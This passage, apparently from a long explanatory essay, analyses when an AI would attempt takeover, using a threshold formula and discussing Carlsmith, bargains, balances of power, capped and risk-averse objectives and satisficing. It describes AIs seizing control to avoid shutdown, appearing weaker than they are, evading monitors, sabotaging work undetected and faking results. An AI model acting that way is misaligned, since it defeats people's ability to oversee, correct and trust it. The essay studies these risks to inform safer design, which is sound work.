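| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.755 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

If failure is worth 0, an agent that finds the near miss worthless will act when its chance of success is just above 1%, while one that values the near miss at 0.95 will act only when that chance is above 96%. Both agents will act when the chance is 99.9%.

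The first column shows that a high retained share deters an agent much less if the agent would keep that share after a failed attempt. The last column applies only if the agent's objective ranks some outcome below being shut down. For an agent that counts only 30.00 mm clips, no outcome is worse than having none. If accepting leaves it with no such clips, then f and r are both 0, and no threat of punishment will raise the threshold. To deter this agent, people would have to make success less likely, reduce what it gains from success, or give it some 30.00 mm clips that it could lose.

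Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) breaks the decision down in much the same way for AI takeover, in which an AI or a group of AIs tries to seize control of the world. He calls r "non-takeover satisfaction", the value of success "ambition", the agent's dislike of what it would have to do "inhibition", and its dislike of failing "failed-takeover aversion". The fifth factor is the probability of success.

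The calculation applies only to an agent that makes plans, considers takeover as an option, and cares about outcomes far enough ahead for takeover to be useful. An AI that has to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose she values getting caught at 0 and the money with life on the run at 1, and her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of an attempt by 0.1. The attempt is then worth 0.4 to her, so she steals if her present life is worth less than that. The company can reduce the risk by paying her more, securing the system or hiring people who are more averse to theft. Carlsmith notes that societies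 also prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting AI takeover, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies on takeover being very easy. It assumes an AI so capable that it could take over in many different ways and would almost certainly succeed. The AI can then ignore f, because it will hardly ever fail, and keep c low, because it can search those routes for one that its inhibitions allow. A rule against lying, for instance, may not cover a misleading statement that the AI doesn't classify as a lie.

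The remaining condition is that control be worth slightly more than the best alternative. Carlsmith considers an AI for which a human-controlled world has 99% of the value of one it controls. It may still take over to get the last 1%. This depends heavily on a low cost. With r = 0.99, f = 0 and c = 0.01, the gain from success only equals the cost, so the AI never acts. If c falls to 0.001, the threshold is 0.991, so an AI with a 99.9% chance of success acts.

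So we can predict takeover in this case without assuming value fragility. Carlsmith points out that the argument may even apply to an AI with excellent values, unless those values include an objection to taking control. Fragility matters more for what happens after a takeover, since it suggests that people will find little of value in the world the AI makes.

An AI that could easily take over may still not want the kind of takeover it could achieve. Carlsmith compares this to a kingdom that you would happily receive as a gift but could only conquer by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If success is worth s instead of 1, the threshold probability of success becomes (r + c − f)/(s − f). With r = 0.95 and s = 0.9, success is worth less than accepting, so the AI doesn't act, however likely it is to succeed.

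An AI may also have other motives. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family. Taking over the world would let them keep checking that the clip exists, but it would mean a month away from home. They might well prefer to stay and be slightly less sure about the clip. A defender of the classic argument can reply that a powerful enough AI could have both, but this assumes an even more powerful AI than before.

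### When takeover is hard

If the AI has, say, a 30% chance of success, whether it acts depends on the size of the gap. With f = 0 and c = 0.01, it acts if its retained share is below 0.29. Carlsmith gives value fragility a larger role in such cases. An AI that expects to find a human-run future nearly worthless has little to lose and may act despite poor odds.

An AI that only wants to make one paperclip is in the opposite position. Bostrom described such an AI taking over the world to make sure it had completed its task. Suppose it is already 99.99% sure that the clip exists. Then r is 0.9999, and if failure means losing the clip, even a takeover attempt with no other downside needs a chance of success above 99.99% to be worthwhile. As Carlsmith says, a 1% risk of losing the clip makes takeover look much less appealing.

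One reader of Carlsmith's framework expected r to be very close to zero for the AIs we are likely to build, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and we wouldn't manage to commit to sharing the future with them. The reader also thought that trying to steer such AIs towards harmless plans would produce plans that looked harmless but shifted the odds further in the AIs' favour.

Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith's 2024 framework, argued that this overlooks what an AI could gain lawfully. It could sell its labour and buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips" without fighting anyone. War is wasteful, a takeover may fail, and everyone whose goals it would frustrate, including other AIs, has a reason to resist. Barnett added that takeover's advantage over compromise may shrink as takeover gets easier. An AI with better odds of winning can presumably demand more in a bargain, so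 r may rise along with p.

How much this helps depends on how the AI values resources. For a maximiser that values every clip equally, r is the fraction of all attainable clips that it can make lawfully, so even a billion clips may be a tiny share. But an AI that gets 99% of the maximum possible value from a small amount of steel might be content with what it can buy.

Barnett also thinks the argument for violent takeover would wrongly imply that the rest of the world should have violently disempowered him by now, since other people are collectively far more powerful than he is and don't share his values. Erich Grunewald replied that Neanderthals could have said the same. War was costly for modern humans too, and no single human controlled the rest, but the Neanderthals still died out, largely because of human activity. Barnett accepted that a less capable population sometimes dies out this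 way, but denied that the more capable one will by default develop goals that lead to the other's extinction. The Neanderthal case doesn't establish how often such extinctions happen, but it does show that the costs of conflict don't always prevent them.

Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that Barnett's lawful alternatives fit into the framework under non-takeover satisfaction. He still worried about a peaceful takeover, in which AIs that had lawfully acquired most of the world's power might decide that humans used too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. A high r makes an AI less likely to break the rules but doesn't protect people from harm the rules permit.

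### Concern for what others want

An agent's retained share is higher if whoever controls the future cares about what that agent wants. Carlsmith calls this niceness. Nice agents give other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, so the fact that aliens don't want to die is itself a reason not to kill them. He doesn't think we should adopt everyone else's preferences as our own, partly because some people are sadists.

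How much an agent benefits from another's concern depends on what both agents value, as well as on the amount of concern. Suppose agent B controls all the resources and puts 90% of its weight on its own objective and 10% on agent A's. If each objective values every unit of steel equally, B maximises the weighted sum by spending everything on itself, and A gets nothing. If each extra unit is worth less than the last, B will share. When the value of a resource share is its square root, B gives A about 1.2% of the steel, and A's retained share is about 0.11. If A needed only 1% of the steel to be fully satisfied, the same gift would give it a retained share of 1. A little concern therefore helps most when an agent's wants need few resources to satisfy. B also has to understand what A wants, since a gift of 30.05 mm clips does nothing for an agent that counts only 30.00 mm ones.

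Carlsmith thinks that decent people also respect the boundaries of those with different values. He imagines law-abiding humans who like paperclips and keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens. By ordinary liberal standards, this is their own business, as stamp collecting would be. He contrasts this attitude with "meddling preferences", which concern what other people do with things that are properly theirs.

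An objective that counts every paperclip in the universe is meddling in this sense. If the 30.00 mm controller cared only about the length of the clips in its own factory, the neighbour's clips wouldn't lower its retained share. But it might still take the neighbour's steel unless it also respected the neighbour's property.

Suppose the paperclip enthusiasts become the most powerful group on Earth without breaking any laws, and everyone else keeps a generous garden while most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty territory. He thinks we may compete with such a group, but that their wanting different things doesn't by itself justify using force against them.

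### Bargains and power-sharing

Agents that don't care about each other can still reach a bargain. Humans might promise an AI a share of the future in return for cooperation, which raises r. The AI will discount the promise by the chance that we break it, so the promise has to be credible. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of taking over, with f = 0 and c = 0.01. Accepting is then at least as good as acting if r is 0.09 or more. A promise worth 0.09 is enough if the AI is sure we will keep it, but the promise must be worth 0.9 if the AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that we will.

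Bargains get harder as the AI gets stronger. If its chance of success is 60%, r has to be at least 0.59, and no promise is enough for an AI that thinks we are as likely to break it as keep it. If it gives us a 70% chance of keeping it, a maximiser with a linear objective needs a promise of about 84% of all resources. An AI that gets 99% of its attainable value from 1% of the resources could accept a promise of that 1%. (An engineer might aim for such an AI by capping its utility.)

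*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is misaligned, wants resources, is stronger than humans and can choose between trading with them and stealing from them. The paper makes these assumptions deliberately and also supposes that humanity can't impose credible sanctions. It still concludes that catastrophe isn't certain, because how the AI treats people depends on its incentives. Without sanctions, those incentives have to come from what the AI gains by trading and what it loses by stealing.

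A law that let courts confiscate an AI's property would restore a sanction. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called A-corps, through which AI agents could acquire resources in ways the legal system can monitor. Courts could seize a misaligned A-corp's assets and dissolve it. Suppose an AI would otherwise have nothing, and lawful holdings give it a retained share of 0.2. Under the threshold formula, its threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.21 if it would lose those holdings after a failed takeover, but only to 0.0125 if it would keep them.

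One objection is that the AI could use its holdings to prepare a takeover. If they raised its chance of success from 10% to 15%, that chance would still be below the new threshold, but a rise to 25% would put it above. *How to Count AIs* replies that misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. This is a fair point about agents that can already hide what they acquire, but the law might give other agents resources they would otherwise lack.

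*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a case in which humans halt an AI, at a loss to both sides, although a credible promise would have prevented this. The paper also shows why the humans may not know how capable the AI is. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI does better by appearing weaker. The people setting the terms would then underestimate p in the formula and offer too little.

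Being able to make binding commitments has its own dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe the party making it will follow through. An AI might earn trust by committing to erase private information it is shown. But the same ability would make threats more believable, which helps with extortion and brinkmanship, and it could prevent anyone from changing course in a crisis.

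Another question is who a bargain should include. Yudkowsky once proposed that an advanced AI should do what existing humans would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully, to the extent that they would agree. Carlsmith argues that if we already share the world with AIs that matter morally, the reasons for including all of humanity probably apply to them too. Excluding them because their values would make the future worse by our standards is risky, since the designers could use the same argument to exclude most humans.

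### Several agents in balance

Many people find a future shaped by several powers less frightening than one shaped by a single power. Carlsmith asks whether this intuition holds if none of the powers shares your values. The pessimistic answer, which he calls multipolar value fragility, is that if many agents optimise hard for values slightly different from yours, the future they make together will be worth very little to you. Dividing the universe between makers of paperclips, staples and drawing pins doesn't help somebody who values none of them. Similarly, the 30.00 mm controller gains nothing from neighbours that make clips of other lengths, whether there is one neighbour or ten.

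He considers whether competition might make each agent optimise less hard, or whether something good might come from different agents having to deal with each other, but finds neither idea very clear. You could also hope that having more agents makes it more likely that one shares your values, but then you are no longer relying on agents who all differ from you.

A balance of power can change whether an agent acts, even if it doesn't make the others' results more valuable to that agent. Rivals reduce p, the chance of success. If an AI can only take over with nine equal partners, it may get just a tenth of the resources. For a maximiser with a linear objective, success is then worth 0.1 instead of 1. With r and f at 0 and c at 0.01, the threshold for p rises from 0.01 to 0.1. If the AI could keep a share of 0.2 by living peacefully alongside the others, joining the takeover would leave it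 worse off even if success were certain.

Ordinary life supports this to some extent. Everybody else on Earth could easily overpower any one selfish person, but that person usually keeps some freedom and property because of laws, moral norms and other people's restraint. A small share of resources can give somebody who mainly wants a comfortable life most of what they want, but it does much less for an agent whose objective is linear in resources on a cosmic scale.

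A balance of power protects only those who have some power in it, or allies who do. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's fear that AIs with different values might make peace with each other but exclude humans, because humans would have nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the technology of liberalism* argued that niceness depends on the ability to attack being widely shared. Being productive isn't enough to secure good treatment, since a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive. On this account, democracy grew once a peasant could easily learn to shoot a knight.

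A balance may also not last. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give humans a share of their resources, and misaligned ones give nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with some probability and remove part of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if the average penalty is smaller than the share aligned variants give away.

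If the monitors come from the same population, they get worse at catching misaligned variants as those variants become more common. In an invented case, aligned variants give away 20% of their resources, a penalty removes half of a variant's resources, and monitoring is 80% reliable at first. Misaligned variants then lose 40% on average, more than aligned variants give away, so they die out. But if they come to make up more than half the population, their average loss falls below 20% and they take over.

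In a talk about the future after AI replaces human labour, Carlsmith raised a related worry that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose out to "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake. One reader thought there was roughly an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, which would let slower-growing groups protect what they had. On that estimate, ignoring the problem loses about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The figure is a guess, but the stability of a balance depends heavily on whether attack or defence is easier.

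### Values that focus on preventing harm

Carlsmith notes that value fragility seems not to apply to agents that mainly want to prevent something, such as suffering. Most ways of arranging the universe contain little suffering. To an agent that cares only about preventing it, a galaxy of paperclips is about as good as a galaxy of rocks, and both are close to ideal. But a paperclip maximiser may have no use for an empty galaxy, which would suit the first agent well.

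Conflict can also be especially bad by such an agent's standards. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of suffering if people shut the agent down, and none if it gains control. A world of paperclips with 2 units of suffering has a retained share of 0.98. If a failed takeover leads to a war that brings the total to 200 units, f is −1. With c = 0.01, the agent does better by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.5%.

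However, the same agent may find a populated world much harder to accept. If a future run by humans would contain 80 units of suffering, its retained share is only 0.2. Carlsmith mentions the common objection that negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, implies killing everybody. An agent that is content with an empty universe might have a reason to bring one about. Such values lower the risk of conflict with a paperclip maximiser, but not necessarily with humans.

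### The same reasoning between humans

*An even deeper atheism* examines what the argument for value fragility implies about other people. The argument is an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Once a powerful optimiser goes beyond the familiar cases where two slightly different utility functions agree, the best outcome by one may be no better by the other than an outcome picked at random. This argument isn't specific to AI, so without a further premise it also applies to two humans.

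Carlsmith writes that some of his friends would happily spend eternity repeating an ideal experience, or living in a machine that simulated one. Yudkowsky thinks such futures would have lost almost everything of value. Carlsmith also notes that classical and negative utilitarians read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would accept an empty one. Even utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might find each other's ideal worlds worthless.

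Taken far enough, the reasoning implies that you can't trust anyone else with the future, or even your future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks many humans would make a far better world than a paperclip maximiser would. But he thinks anyone who accepts the argument for AIs should explain why it doesn't also apply to humans. One possible answer is that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but he calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended.

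He suggests treating much of the problem as one of power. People have always had different values, and they get along partly because nobody can impose theirs on everyone else. Complete control by any single agent, human or machine, would be frightening. He adds that this view isn't necessarily comforting, because AI may upset existing balances of power.

A commenter objected that this reasoning implies population growth is bad for each of us. If other people's values differ from ours, every new person shifts some of our share of power to somebody with the wrong values. Yet a world of 8 billion people doesn't seem worse for its inhabitants than one of 800 million. The commenter thought a world of 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs, might be no worse either, unless the AIs were warlike, poorly integrated into our culture or inclined to unite against us.

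Another reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that it depends on who the new people are. Some people cooperate only while it suits them and would betray you as soon as the situation changed. The reader thought such people do enough damage at about 1% of the population, and that 90% would be terrible.

The threshold formula is consistent with both replies. Most people have little chance of seizing power, would hate much of what it involved, and already have a life they would be sorry to lose, so adding more of them is safe even if their ideal worlds differ from yours. The people in the second reply differ mainly in having a low c, so only poor odds and the fear of losing what they have hold them back. An AI with the same indifference to betrayal could behave well for years and then betray its partners once its chances improved, whether its values were a near miss for theirs or entirely different.

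## Building tolerance into the objective

An agent that places little value on a near miss has little to lose by acting against it, so a designer may want an objective that gives near misses more value. The designer can widen the range of outcomes that count in full, give partial credit outside that range, or set a level above which more of something adds no value. Each change leads the agent to accept outcomes it would otherwise try to replace, but a maximiser still has an incentive to reduce any remaining chance that it has failed. The figures below are invented unless attributed to a named source.

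### An acceptance band

An acceptance band gives full value to every outcome x within a tolerance δ of the target t:

$$U(x) = 1 \text{ if } |x - t| \le \delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

As in the single-paperclip example, widening the tolerance band only moves the sharp cutoff. If the agent accepts any length within 0.1 mm of 30.00 mm, it keeps a 30.05 mm clip but would melt down a 30.11 mm one for any chance of a better clip.

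When the agent is unsure of a clip's length, its expected utility is the probability that the clip is inside the band, so a maximiser tries to raise that probability. Suppose the lengths of a machine's clips follow a bell curve with a mean of 30.00 mm and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm.

| Tolerance | Chance that a clip counts | Most that a better machine could add |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 mm | 8.0% | 92.0 points |
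| ±0.1 mm | 68.3% | 31.7 points |
| ±0.2 mm | 95.4% | 4.6 points |
| ±0.3 mm | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

The agent will want a perfect machine at every tolerance if the machine is free, and at every tolerance except the widest if it costs the equivalent of one percentage point.

In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares gives an enchanted broom a utility of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even with this modest-sounding task, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can gain up to 0.001 in expected utility by making more certain, and it has no other goal to use its spare resources for.

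### Partial credit

Partial credit falls with distance from the target. The simplest version falls evenly and runs out at a distance w:

$$U(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|x - t|}{w}\right)$$

With w at 1 mm, this is the graded rule from the single-paperclip example. An agent that adds up the credit for all its clips will trade accuracy for quantity. It prefers 1,100 clips worth 0.95 each, a total of 1,045, to 1,000 exact ones, so a designer who needs exact clips would get none.

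Exact success still scores highest, so the agent tries for it whenever trying is safe and lowers the score very little. Suppose the agent has a 30.05 mm clip, which scores 0.95, and can try to exchange it for an exact one, which scores 1. If the attempt fails, it keeps the old clip. If trying lowers the score by 0.001, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 2%.

A rounded curve weakens this incentive. If utility falls with the square of the distance from the target, so that U = 1 − (x − t)²/w², the same clip is worth 0.9975. The agent then needs a 40% chance of success to justify trying if each attempt carries a penalty of 0.001, and it never tries if the penalty is 0.0025 or more. The curve is nearly flat close to the target, where the designer probably cares least about small differences.

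The designer can also combine partial credit with a band, giving full credit within 0.1 mm of the target and gradually less beyond that. This removes both the sudden drop in credit at the band's edge and the preference for an exact length. An agent that knows its clip is 30.05 mm long then gains nothing by replacing it, though an agent that can't measure its clip still gains by reducing the chance that the clip is outside the band.

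### A cap

A cap limits how much an agent can gain from quantity. If n is the number of clips and N is the cap, the formula is

$$U(n) = \frac{\min(n, N)}{N}$$

With a cap of 1,000, the agent values 1,000 clips as much as a million, so it has no reason to take the rest of the world's steel to make extra clips. If it has only 600, it will still compete for enough steel to make 400 more.

The agent may also doubt that it has reached 1,000 clips. A 1% chance of being one clip short lowers its expected utility by only 0.00001, and making a few spare clips would cover that shortfall. A 1% chance that its sensors have failed and there are no clips at all lowers it by 0.01, a thousand times as much. An agent that has apparently finished therefore has most to gain by ruling out total failure, even if only a strange explanation could account for it.

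Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the example of an AI told to make between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom argues that a sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so it would keep working to reduce that probability, perhaps by building an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it might have gone wrong.

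Caps can also help a designer rank one goal above another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts a bounded task reward last in a list of five goals, below deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact. Without a bound, enough task reward could outweigh any fixed penalty for lying. If the reward can't exceed 1 and the penalty for a lie is 1,000, even the full reward can't make up for a definite lie. But a maximiser that added these two numbers together would still accept almost a 0.1% risk of lying in return for the full reward.

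### Exactly 10 million paperclips a year

Suppose an AI's only objective is to make exactly 10 million paperclips every year. By Bostrom's reasoning, it would seize the world's resources to check its count more and more thoroughly. The opposing argument is that seizing them would put future production at risk. People would resist and might win, or re-engineering the planet might cause a disaster the AI hadn't foreseen. Either is more likely than a counting error that thousands of recounts have missed.

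Suppose each successful year is worth 1 and the AI expects to operate for 1,000 years. After ordinary recounts, the chance of an undetected error in any year is e. Seizing control would make the AI's checking perfect, but with probability q the attempt fails and production ends for good. The AI expects 1,000(1 − e) successful years if it leaves the world alone and 1,000(1 − q) if it tries to seize control, so it makes the attempt only if q is smaller than e.

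If e is one in a billion and q is 1%, the AI would sacrifice ten expected years to gain a millionth of a year. Even a one in a million chance of the seizure failing would be a thousand times the risk it removed. The opposing argument is clearly right on these figures.

It depends on ordinary checking being very good, and requiring an exact count makes that harder. If the AI's count has a standard deviation of 100 clips, its chance of making exactly 10 million is only about 0.4%, so it would benefit greatly from better counting. If the designer accepts anything within 1,000 clips of the target, errors of this size almost never matter. This tolerance doesn't address the possibility that the whole factory is an illusion, which the AI can't rule out by recounting with the same sensors. If the AI thinks the chance of this is one in a million, and only seizing control would let it detect and fix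 the problem, then seizing control is worthwhile if the risk of failure is below one in a million.

The AI may also spend more on checking than its designer would like without trying to take over the world. Suppose that renting a data centre for the full 1,000 years would cut the annual error from one in a million to one in a billion, but carry a one in 100 million chance of provoking people into closing the factory immediately. The AI would gain about a thousandth of a successful year and lose about a hundred-thousandth of a year on average, so it rents the data centre. A second data centre would carry the same risk and gain at most a millionth of a year, so the AI doesn't rent another.

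A more serious problem is that the AI may have other reasons to seize control. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people shut the factory down permanently. The AI then expects only about 99 successful years out of 1,000. If seizing control would remove this risk, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above about 10%. An objective that renews every year gives the AI future successes to lose by rebelling, but the AI may also rebel to protect them.

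A single order for 10 million clips with no deadline is riskier in a different way. Once the clips exist, a failed seizure needn't destroy them, so the AI may have little to lose by checking forever. A midnight deadline removes that incentive, because nothing the AI does afterward can change whether the clips existed by then. It may still take drastic steps before the deadline, but it has less time to take them.

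The online reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* ask how to request ten paperclips from an AI without also asking it to devote the universe to making sure they exist. Readers suggested limiting the AI's computing cycles, energy and working area. Another reader proposed telling it to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world in any other way. That reader argued that an AI unable to understand the second part couldn't be expected to understand "make 10 paperclips" either. But an undisturbed world is much harder to define than a paperclip because it has far more attributes that the designer could leave out.

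### What a wider target lets in

A wider band is easier to satisfy, but it accepts more outcomes that the designer would reject. Suppose the clips go through a dispenser that jams on any clip whose length is more than 0.15 mm from 30.00 mm. A band of ±0.1 mm accepts no clips that jam it. With a band of ±0.2 mm, a quarter of the accepted range jams the dispenser, and with ±0.3 mm, half does. If the longest accepted clips are slightly cheaper to make, an agent using either of the wider bands may make only those, and then every clip would jam.

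A band of 0.15 mm would match what the designer needs. But with the machine described earlier, only 86.6% of clips would fall inside it, so the agent could still gain up to 13.4 percentage points from a better machine. To remove that incentive by widening the band, the designer would have to accept clips that jam the dispenser.

Small tolerances also compound. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. With five independent factors and every score equally likely, the average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. A designer who allows each factor to fall 10% short of the maximum could end up with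 a future worth 0.59. With twenty factors, the same tolerance allows a future worth 0.12.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. If so, a band wide enough to satisfy a very powerful AI would include many futures that are poor on most of these views. The designer of a paperclip factory has an easier job, because a dispenser works equally well with a range of clips.

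Their analysis of moral views with an upper limit on value also shows why it matters what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can probably affect only a tiny part of the total. A curve that levels off is almost straight over such a short stretch, so the view behaves as though it had no limit.

The same can happen with paperclips. Suppose utility is 1 − e^(−n/K), where K sets how quickly the curve levels off, and the agent can make at most a million clips. If n counts every clip in the world and K is a trillion, the agent is almost indifferent between a certain half million more clips and an even chance of a million or none, so it acts much like an agent with no cap on its utility. If n counts only the agent's own clips and K is 100,000, the certain half million has an expected utility of 0.993 and the gamble has 0.5.

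If an objective includes bad things as well as good ones, the designer can cap each total separately, or subtract the bad from the good and cap the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare ten units of good and one of bad with five units of good and none of bad. If the curve is 1 − e^(−n/2), separate caps give the first option 0.60 and the second 0.92, so the agent accepts fewer good things to avoid the bad one. Capping the difference gives 0.99 and 0.92, so the agent chooses the first option.

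With separate caps on good and bad, an agent that has nearly all the good it can use has little left to do except remove the bad. It might travel to the other side of the world to remove one faulty clip. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that, on a view of this kind, a single star system's worth of bad things could keep a civilisation spread across all reachable stars from being even half as good as possible. If a single cap applies to good minus bad, the agent is much more tolerant, perhaps too much so. It gives a million and ten good clips plus a million faulty ones the same score as ten good clips alone.

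### AIs that are averse to risk

Designers who can't specify everything an AI wants might still influence how it values resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Salamon presented the general idea earlier in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, crediting the work mostly to Carl Shulman. Her presentation starts with the example of a confined AI deciding whether to attempt an escape.

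Thornley and MacAskill recommend the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how averse it is to risk. With α at 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63 and $394 is worth 0.98, while no sum is worth more than 1. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of payment. A failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. An offer of $394 is then just enough to make it cooperate, because 0.51 × 0.98 is slightly more than 0.5. Forethought calculates that this comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI that valued resources linearly would demand more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer.

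With the cap, the size of the prize hardly matters, and the AI's choice depends mainly on the probabilities. If the AI has a 52% chance of rebelling successfully and sees only a 51% chance of being paid, no offer is large enough. Forethought accepts that the proposal won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win, and hopes to make deals with less powerful AIs first. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that this would remove early warnings, since AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its own misalignment would provide a warning without the damage of a rebellion.

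An AI with this utility function makes the same choices between gambles regardless of its existing wealth, so it wants a free dollar whether it has ten dollars or a million. A higher α can also make it more willing to be dishonest for small gains. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the expected utility of stealing from 0.09 to 0.63, but that of cooperating only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the AI switches from cooperating to stealing.

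The designer doesn't need to get α exactly right. If α is 0.000001, the AI is nearly neutral about risks of around $1,000, and the payment needed in the rebellion example rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable if the AI's work is valuable enough. The AI can also want paperclips, staples or anything else, as long as it is averse to risk in resources. These are the main reasons Forethought considers risk aversion a broader target than an objective such as following instructions.

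The function has an upper limit but no lower one, and the AI's utility falls faster as outcomes get worse. Forethought warns that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly increased the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained objective of maximising welfare.

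Training also might not have the intended effect when the stakes are very high. Developers could train an AI on gambles for less than $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. As *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* points out, they would have to hope that the AI would behave the same way if it got such a chance.

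### AIs that are cheap to satisfy

An AI may already have unintended preferences that developers could easily satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving such an AI most of what it wants, unless developers catch it undermining their control. If the AI wants high scores from a grader, developers could give it a high score after every task and reserve a small bonus for good work. This nearly maximizes the AI's objective without changing it.

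In the proposal's main example, the AI wouldn't trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% risk of getting 0. If all its unintended preferences were this easy to satisfy, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were almost as high as its confidence that developers would keep rewarding it. According to the proposal, this probably wouldn't hold back an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

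Developers would first have to find out what the AI wants. The proposal is to offer it choices on real tasks and ask it directly, but an AI might not believe the offer or might think that admitting a preference would count against it. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, the model mostly denied having its own preferences. In one of two trials, it reluctantly chose a charitable donation.

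The AI might also have a hidden, more ambitious goal. Suppose it puts 90% of its weight on its score and 10% on a goal that it could achieve only by taking control. Once it has a perfect score, it has 0.9 to lose, so it will risk that on a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. But if it could sabotage its work with no chance of detection, its score would be safe either way, and only the ambitious goal would affect its choice. The proposal warns that meeting the easily satisfied preferences could make the ambitious ones more influential in this way.

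A contented AI may also work less hard. The prospect of a reward may be what makes it keep trying after its code repeatedly fails a test. If developers give it 0.95 for cooperating and up to 0.05 for good work, it loses little by being lazy. If they instead give it 0.5 for cooperating and up to 0.5 for good work, it has ten times as much to gain from working hard, but also from faking the results.

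## Choosing what is good enough instead of what is best

A designer can also keep the objective and change how the agent chooses. A maximiser whose objective has a band or a cap still looks for the option with the highest expected utility, so it can keep acting to reduce any remaining doubt that it has met its target. Satisficers, quantilizers and aspiration-based agents can settle for less than the best option they know of. The figures for clips and machines below are invented.

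### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour guided by an aspiration level, the point at which a result counts as good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the examples of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough, and an animal that needs enough food to survive the night but not the most it could find.

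For an agent with a utility function, the aspiration level becomes a threshold τ on expected utility. The agent accepts an option a if

$$EU(a) \ge \tau$$

Suppose a machine makes an exact clip 92% of the time, and a free upgrade would raise that to 99%. A maximiser installs the upgrade, but a satisficer with a threshold of 90% has no reason to, because the machine already meets it.

The rule of taking any option that is good enough doesn't determine which one the agent takes. A person looking for an apartment takes the first good one, but an agent that compares all its options at once needs another way to choose. The rule also doesn't determine what the agent does when no option is good enough.

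Shinriki and colleagues study a learning rule that covers both cases. The agent scores each option by multiplying its share of past trials by its average result minus the target, then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the target is 90%, machine A has made exact clips in 80% of its 80 trials, and machine B in 60% of its 20 trials. A scores 0.8 × (−0.1), or −0.08, and B scores 0.2 × (−0.3), or −0.06, so the agent tries B, the worse machine. If the success rates stay the same, it will keep giving B about a quarter of its trials forever. With a target of 70%, it would have stayed with A.

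Shinriki and colleagues confirm that an agent keeps exploring when its target is out of reach. In their simulations, adjusting the target in light of the evidence reduced the agent's losses. So a designer who sets the target too high may get an agent that keeps searching instead of settling on a good enough option.

### What a threshold does with a near miss

Under a sharp objective, an option's expected utility is the probability that it meets the objective exactly. A clip known to be 30.05 mm long therefore has an expected utility of zero and fails every threshold above zero. The table compares this with the graded rule, whose score falls evenly to zero as the error grows to 1 mm.

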